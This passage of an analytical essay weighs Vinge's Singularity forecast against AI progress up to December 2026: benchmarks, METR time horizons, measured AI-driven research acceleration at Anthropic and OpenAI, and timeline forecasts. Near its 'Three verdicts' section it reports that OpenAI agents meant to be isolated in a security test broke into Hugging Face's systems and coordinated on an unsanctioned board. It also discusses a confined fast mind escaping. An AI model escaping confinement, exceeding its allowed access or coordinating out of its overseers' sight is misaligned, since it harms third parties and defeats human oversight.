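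An illustration that Vinge gave in 1997, which More reprinted, provides a test for such claims. If a time traveller brought Mark Twain to the present, Vinge said, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish. After the Singularity, people would be in the goldfish's position. A visitor from 1993 would find the AI of 2025 astonishing, but could learn within an afternoon what a chatbot does and why companies were spending so much on it.

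Vinge's forecast also required a greater-than-human intelligence. Altman wrote that humanity was "close to building" digital superintelligence, so by his account the event Vinge forecast had not yet happened.

Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, used the word "Singularity" more freely. In January 2026 David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, posted that he had done more personal programming projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. Musk replied, "We have entered the Singularity." Later that month he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest. Both statements can be true only if the Singularity comes before AI smarter than any human, whereas Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to come first. Holz described intelligence amplification, one of Vinge's routes to superhuman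 intelligence, but completing more programming projects does not show that he had reached it.

Musk also saw the very early stages of the Singularity in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days it had about 1.5 million registered agents, which posted about consciousness, religion and their human owners. The site superficially resembled Vinge's route in which a large network wakes up. The security company Wiz examined its exposed database and found only about 17,000 people behind the agents, an average of 88 agents per person. Wiz also found that the site did not prevent people from posing as agents. *MIT Technology Review* called the episode "peak AI theater".

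Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton had published a broader reply to such claims in April 2025, two months before Altman's essay. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and argue that its effects will take decades to spread because organisations change slowly, however fast the inventions arrive. They expect people to remain in control. Their argument is stronger against Altman's picture of a society already in a takeoff than against Vinge's forecast, which concerns the creation of a superhuman intelligence. Someone could create one long before most businesses had learned to use its predecessors.

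In a short 2010 post, the statistician Cosma Shalizi rejected the timing, declaring that the Singularity had already happened, that it was usually called the Industrial Revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. Farrell's later essay argues similarly, treating the current debate as a minor sequel to that upheaval. Vinge's comparison with Mark Twain, who lived through much of it, shows why Vinge would have disagreed. Despite the disruption, people before and after the Industrial Revolution were equally intelligent and could have explained their worlds to each other.

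Kurzweil uses "Singularity" for something later and larger than Vinge did. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he still expects AI to reach human level by 2029, but he places the Singularity around 2045, when he thinks people will have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence a millionfold. Superhuman machines could therefore fulfill Vinge's forecast in 2029, sixteen years before Kurzweil's Singularity.

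Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the statement closest to Vinge's idea of a runaway. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on the next generation of AI, and that one generation might be able to build the next by itself within a year or two. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" because he thinks the usual vocabulary has too many associations with science fiction.

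Vinge expected a greater-than-human mind to drive the acceleration, whereas Amodei described an acceleration that had started with people still in charge. A defender of Vinge could reply that a company's staff and its models together already form an amplified intelligence, but Vinge did not count a change as the Singularity if nobody could recognise it.

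## Whether superhuman intelligence existed by December 2026

Vinge's forecast depends on whether somebody has created a greater-than-human intelligence, although most people who claim that the Singularity has begun point to the pace of change. His descriptions of such an intelligence provide three tests. In 2007 he spoke of creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. In 1993 he described weak superhumanity, a human-level mind that runs much faster than a human one. He also expected a runaway, in which such minds build better ones on ever shorter time scales. The forecast could come true without a runaway, but a sustained one would be strong evidence that something superhuman was driving it.

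According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), the newest systems are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November. The companies themselves claim less than Vinge's 2007 wording requires. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the earlier GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of the "AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, went further and said that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that remark in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, then describes the model as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom.

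### Mathematics

Brown's claim is easiest to defend in mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 contains the hardest, which are research-level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. Epoch later corrected errors affecting 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and in June 2026 published a new version with 43 problems in Tier 4, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the model then solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

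The problems cover many specialities, so probably no single mathematician could match that score. But the score doesn't measure the ability to find questions worth asking, because somebody else chose each problem, knew it had an answer, and wrote it so that a program could mark it.

More recent work comes closer to research. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof rules out mistakes in the reasoning, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and decide whether the result matters, which takes much longer than writing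 the manuscripts did.

In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had, "working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis", a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a site that collects news bearing on AI predictions, quotes Ars Technica's judgement that the proof "seems to be solid". If it is, the proof would be a remarkable case of intelligence amplification by a person and a machine working together, though it is unclear how much each contributed. A separate proof by people, of a more general version of the hypothesis, is also under review.

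On 3 December, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that American security agencies and large technology companies were urging everyone to move quickly to new encryption methods, after what the agencies described as recent advances. He took this as a sign of what AI can do but postponed a full account until the facts were clearer.

None of this meets the 2007 standard. Vinge knew in 1993 that a machine could beat almost everyone at chess, and he did not count that machine as superhuman. Mathematics is much broader than chess, but it also lets a machine check its own answers and practise on them.

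### Unfamiliar games and ordinary computers

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well a player copes with something new. Its interactive games have no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but in March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent.

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differ because the tests used different harnesses, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory-management features that OpenAI designed. The foundation uses the Standard score to compare models.

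The second score is arguably more relevant to Vinge's forecast, because he asked what people could build, and people have built a model with good memory tools. But deciding what to remember is part of learning a new game, and the adapter may do some of that for the model. Even a score of 99.9 per cent would show only that a machine had caught up with people at games people can already solve. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

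OSWorld, first published in 2024, tests whether a model can do ordinary jobs on a desktop computer, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. TecAdmin, citing Anthropic's own table, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3 per cent on version 2.1. People completed about 72 per cent of the original tasks, but the test has changed since, so the two scores are not comparable. In any case, a score below 100 per cent on routine office tasks is weak evidence of superhuman intelligence.

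### Work that needs judgement

Models do worst on tasks where nobody can write down in advance what a good answer looks like. METR, which measures time horizons, added such tasks to its tests in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In the first, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In the second, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

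Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's general capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The industry analysts Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that performance also varies a lot between professions. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, usually one of language models' strengths.

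Research is the most relevant case because Vinge's runaway depends on machines being good at it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

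Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been strict. Both models were also out of date by December. Still, Epoch's and METR's November results, with newer models and different judges, support the same conclusion.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The speed that weak superhumanity requires already exists. AI Forecast Ledger mentions a history professor who reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took 22 minutes to identify the creator of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808, finding a new archival source in the process. Tests are still needed to establish whether a system working at that speed is as able as a person.

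Time horizons are the most widely used evidence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines them by how long tasks take people, so a horizon doesn't show how long the model takes. A model with a twelve-hour horizon may take twenty minutes to finish a job that takes a person twelve hours, or it may fail.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how the horizons are calculated. Researchers run each model about eight times on every task and time skilled people doing the same tasks. They then fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way.

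The choice of percentage makes a huge difference. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours for 50 per cent and 1 hour 10 minutes for 80 per cent. Those two points fix the whole curve, so it is possible to work out what the same curve implies for higher reliability:

| Chance of success | Length of task for Claude Opus 4.6 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | METR |
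| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes | METR |
| 90% | about 18 minutes | extending the curve |
| 99% | about 20 seconds | extending the curve |

The last two rows are only approximate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI, while longer ones get steadily harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's exponential trend look more impressive than it was, and it makes the curve's exact value at 18 minutes or 20 seconds unreliable. The general pattern remains that a worker who succeeds half the time at one length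 of task has to be given far shorter tasks before an employer can rely on the results.

### Why METR distrusts readings above 16 hours

Finding the 50 per cent point requires tasks that a model fails about as often as it completes. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, that point lies beyond most of the tasks, and a few results or a small change to the method can move the estimate by hours. In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks, and the revised horizons of 14 models mostly fell within the earlier margins of error. By March the set was running out of tasks that were hard enough. METR (2026) then warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices and disclosed that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. In May it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon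 of at least 16 hours, and it called measurements above that unreliable.

METR responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, METR had to estimate how long people would take on some of the longest tasks, so part of the trend now rests on those estimates.

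The results look much weaker inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on how its own researchers use agents, reports a 46 per cent success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tests, models succeed about as often on tasks more than ten times as long. The technology writer Naam makes a similar comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using an 80 per cent success rate. Naam calculates from the companies' own data that AI reaches this rate on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

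Some of that gap was to be expected. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. Forecasters also derived the longer figures from a rule of thumb that converts general test scores into time horizons, rather than measuring them directly. But differences between programmers alone cannot explain a factor of 33 or 41. Benchmarks select for tasks with clear instructions and a definite right answer, and much real work has neither.

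### Whether many copies make a faster mind

Companies get most of their speed from running many agents at once. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at the same time, and over a tenth at least sixteen.

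Running many agents at once is different from what Vinge described. His imaginary prisoner thinks a million times faster than the jailers and so gets years of uninterrupted thought, in which each idea can build on the one before. A thousand agents working for a day do a thousand days of work in parallel. The difference doesn't matter for work that divides neatly, such as Sumner's file-by-file translation of Bun, but extra agents add little to a job in which each step depends on the last.

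A single agent can't think for subjective years either. According to TecAdmin, Fable 5.2 can consider a million tokens at a time, very roughly 750,000 words. That is a lot of text, but little compared with what a person experiences in a lifetime. Anything beyond it has to go into notes, which the agent may not use well.

Running several copies of an agent improves reliability when someone can check the answers. If an agent succeeds 46 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, five attempts will include at least one success about 95 per cent of the time. If a program can identify the correct answer, five quick and unreliable agents are as useful as one reliable expert. Without a check, the researcher has to work out which of the five answers to believe. The real figure is lower than 95 per cent because agents tend to repeat the same mistakes, but the calculation shows why machines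 have progressed much faster in mathematics and coding than in choosing what to study.

### Measures of AI-led research

The most important evidence about what Vinge called a runaway, now usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), comes from companies that use AI to build AI. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold Anthropic has set itself, the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one.

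In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the overall speed-up had exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

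METR had changed its mind quickly. In its review the previous May, it had considered Claude Opus 4.6 incapable of research and development in key fields (METR, 2026).

METR published a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. The public version of their report centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The table compares the main findings with the two companies' own measurements.

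| Who measured | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| METR | Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025, against its earlier rate | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR | The same comparison, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times as fast |
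| OpenAI | Research tasks of 2–4 hours that agents complete alone | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| OpenAI | Research tasks of 4–8 hours that agents complete alone | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| OpenAI | Growth of its own version of the index since August 2025 | 16.4 points a year, against 14 in Epoch AI's figures |

Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent is the most striking but the least independent, because the company used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. OpenAI's task figures may understate progress, because researchers may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve. iXBT reports that OpenAI acknowledges a change in the mix of tasks may have affected its figures.

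### Is AI causing the acceleration?

METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on analysis choices, and reasonable alternatives give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The lower figure for all developers together suggests that some of the change is particular to Anthropic. Naam thinks much of it was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong forum commenter dprkay (2026) prefers a model with a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump plus a moderate acceleration fits the data quite well.

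METR's guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration but leave open how much AI contributed. Both could be right, since a company can spend more on staff, experiments and data without speeding up the growth of its training runs. METR did examine Anthropic's headcount but has not been able to publish most of the reasoning behind its 80 per cent estimate.

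The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and in METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers felt faster with AI but worked more slowly. A twelvefold gain for individuals is also compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI makes 55 per cent of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole goes about twice as fast, and the remaining 45 per cent takes up about nine tenths of the time.

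People still do much of that remaining work. The iXBT report describes interviews in which OpenAI's staff credited humans with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff working on safety and the later stages of training credited humans with all of them. Researchers on the first stage of training had developed some solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the agent at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

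Naam interprets the same period much less dramatically. He argues that the length of task OpenAI's agents can handle at 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If AI were improving itself at an accelerating rate, he would expect to see it in these results first. However, his figures depend on an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and gains appear late at a level as demanding as 80 per cent. Over the longer period from March to October, OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled.

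### What a runaway would require

A twofold speed-up would not in itself be a runaway. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages:

1. better models provide more research labour;
2. more labour adds to the total research effort;
3. more effort produces better models.

For a runaway, the loop has to be strong enough to keep accelerating even if the amount of computing power stays fixed.

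One measurement can't settle this. Suppose each gain in ability leads to a further gain half as large. One unit of progress by people then becomes 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which approaches 2, so progress never goes more than twice as fast. If each gain instead leads to another of equal size, the total is also 2 after one round, but it then keeps growing without limit. A company that measured a doubling once could be in either situation.

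Davidson thinks the evidence for the first stage is now much stronger than he had expected, because a moderate improvement in models brought a large increase in useful labour. He is less certain about the second, because extra labour eventually stops helping if experiments need scarce computing power. A doubling without any obvious shortage rules out the strictest version of this argument, but shortages could still appear. He changed his view of the third stage only slightly, and concludes that the loop "could go either way".

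METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next year, but its researchers changed their minds about this several times as they received more data. Most of what they learned about bottlenecks is missing from the public version. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that mattered most. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found that the report "is missing too much", and notes that METR depends on the company's cooperation for its access.

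### Three verdicts

No known system surpasses humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. The failures at judgement are enough to settle this, since people need to remain better in only one dimension. One can fairly object that this standard is absurdly strict. No human genius is better than everyone else at everything, and a machine could prove the great conjectures of mathematics and still fail to impress METR's researchers with its ideas for tests. Under Vinge's looser 1993 wording, "greater than human", a defender of his forecast could argue that the best mathematical models qualify, but Vinge would have had to abandon his own view of chess programs to agree.

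The companies also have better models than the public does. METR saw three that Anthropic had trained since the summer, the last finished in September or October. According to McCandlish, METR still concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

Weak superhumanity has not arrived either, although it is the closest of the three. Machines can do clearly specified, easily checked work in days that would take people months. On longer and vaguer work they are still fast, but less able than the people they would replace. One objection to this conclusion comes from Vinge's own essay. He argued that nobody could safely confine a fast mind, and the confined mind in his example could be unreliable and still escape with one good idea. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a security test, broke into the systems of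 the AI company Hugging Face. METR's investigation that August found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Vinge's warning about confinement therefore seems to apply to machines below the level he had in mind. But human hackers break into companies too, so a successful break-in does not prove that a mind is superhuman.

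AI is probably speeding up its own development at Anthropic, by a factor that could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Nobody has shown that the acceleration sustains itself, and people still choose the direction of the work. Vinge expected minds greater than human to drive the runaway, and no such mind is known to exist. But the first year of a real runaway might look exactly like this. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Most of the evidence that could show whether she is right is in the part that Anthropic removed.

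## How likely arrival by 2030 now looks

At the end of 2026, Vinge's window has four years left, and no known system is superhuman. Forecasters give dates from 2027 to 2116 for events similar to the one he predicted. Much of that range comes from forecasting different events, but some comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

### What each forecast dates

A much-quoted forecast comes from the website Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions. In July 2026, its forecast for the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was August 2028. To qualify, a system must pass a Turing test of the kind used in a former chatbot competition, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to it. It must also do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of everyday language, and learn an old Atari game from less than 100 hours of play. A system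 could meet all these criteria and still be far from superhuman.

Metaculus also asks about "general AI", which is a harder standard. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the question, the first condition is passing a two-hour Turing test that uses text, images and audio, with judges who try to expose the system as a machine. The system must also answer questions in dozens of academic subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026 Metaculus's users expected such a system in October 2032. The superhuman intelligence Vinge forecast may arrive earlier, since it doesn't need to be able to assemble a model car. It may also arrive later, since most of the conditions require only ordinary human competence.

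In February 2025, Metaculus users expected the first superintelligent AI about 42 months after the first weakly general AI, which they then forecast for October 2027. That would put superintelligence in April 2031, four months after Vinge's window closes. If weakly general AI arrives in August 2028 instead, the same interval gives early 2032.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the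 median expert gave a median date of 2050 and a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80 and 25 per cent figures gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, so the chance by 2030 must be lower.

In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Asked when machines could take over every occupation, the researchers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

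*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives the earliest dates. Its forecasters work at the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. All of them expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that an AI company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human team in the world working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the work much.

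| Forecast | Event | Date | Compared with Vinge's event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Narrower, since it covers only AI research |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Closest to his 2007 wording |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | Much weaker |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Slightly weaker |
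| Metaculus, 2026 | General AI | October 2032 | Weaker in mind, but needs a robot |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | People merge with AI | 2045 | A later stage |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 | Broader, since it includes physical work |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Weaker in ability, but must be affordable and on sale |
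| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation | 2116 | Broader, since it includes physical work |

Differing definitions explain some of these gaps well. Kurzweil's two dates, for example, are for different events. The AI Impacts result is more worrying. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the two dates should be close, yet they are 69 years apart. Many respondents evidently had no settled view, and the wording of the question influenced their answers.

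Definitions can't explain the gap between Lifland and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the best experts, while the institute's AGI has to beat only the 90th percentile, so on definitions alone Lifland's date should be later. The institute's conditions about price, sale and agreement might add a few years, but not twenty. The panel also answered six months earlier, which explains a little more. The rest is disagreement about AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such disputes depend less on technical knowledge than on assumptions about whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether technical progress keeps to its path.

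### How one report moved the dates

Eli Lifland and his colleagues say that METR's November study of Anthropic influenced them more than anything else. METR attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up to AI. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. Lifland's median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

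Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a speed-up that sounds modest could matter so much. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. METR was confident that compute had not grown faster than before, so algorithms must account for all the acceleration. If each had contributed half of the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement with the same computing power takes nine (3²) times as much labour.

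Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses that AI is now multiplying researchers' labour about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported. If the gains keep compounding, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Each step in this argument is uncertain. The staff's figure is self-reported, and Lifland and his colleagues concede that such reports may be too optimistic. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. If we replace 1.9 with METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which counts other companies' models, AI's share of the speed-up is about 1.3. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. When an observation has a 4 per cent chance under a model, either the model or the observation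 may be wrong. Lifland and his colleagues changed their dates a great deal but said little about doubting METR's number.

One of their older methods did not depend on that number. In August the AI Futures Project was forecasting the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would keep rather than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would need a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, near the top of what METR's controlled experiment found, the date would be about a year later.

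Both dates are well inside Vinge's window, but an Automated Coder is only a good programmer, and a superhuman mind would have to come after it. One member of the group, Brendan Halstead, gave the Automated Coder a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030.

The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks that people are right to expect AI sooner but that some are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks the METR report should not have changed anyone's forecast so much, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

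### The record of earlier forecasts

People have extrapolated trends to dates like Vinge's for more than a century. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of accelerating progress based on the growth of coal extraction. By 1909 he had extended it to human thought, and Fisher and Severini report that he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Like Vinge, Adams measured a real trend, but he could not infer the course of human thought from coal output.

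I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That wording commits him to little more than 50 per cent, so being wrong does not count heavily against him. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, was much bolder, writing the same year that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

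In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead. This suggests that many forecasters chose dates near enough to be interesting but far enough away that nobody would hold them to their predictions. Vinge's range ran from 12 to 37 years after he wrote.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' predictions were no different from other people's, and many writers have repeated this. Grace later noticed that their data did not record who was an expert, and that they had misread a column on how each person had arrived at a prediction. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

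The long list of failed forecasts is weaker evidence about 2030 than it looks. Until a human-level or superhuman machine exists, every forecast that has reached its date must have failed, and the ones that might succeed are still open. The list would look the same in 2026 whether the event was due in 2029 or in 2129. It is much better evidence about forecasting methods. A forecaster's confidence did not indicate whether the forecast would prove right, and extrapolating a smooth curve helped only if the curve measured the right thing.

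Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Many respondents differed between the two surveys, which weakens the comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 people in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Experts' rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, small increases for a year in which the models improved so much.

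Experts on the same panel gave a median forecast that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability. Before the survey closed, METR announced that a model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since the progress they promised within six months took six to eighteen. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he was partly judging his own side. He was also scoring forecasts of steady progress, and someone can predict next year's test scores accurately without knowing what score a superhuman mind would get.

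Individual forecasters have also changed their minds in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, the year they considered most likely, although their medians were somewhat later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) found that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Their November date is therefore the latest of several large revisions in under two years, and another may follow.

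During 2025, Metaculus's users brought their forecast date for weakly general AI forward from October 2027 to April 2027. By July 2026 they had moved it later, to August 2028, even though AI models had improved greatly. Perhaps they came to doubt that anybody would run the required tests, since the chatbot competition among them no longer exists. Their date for general AI has hardly changed, from July 2032 in early 2025 to September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 and October 2032 in July 2026.

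### What 22 empty years imply

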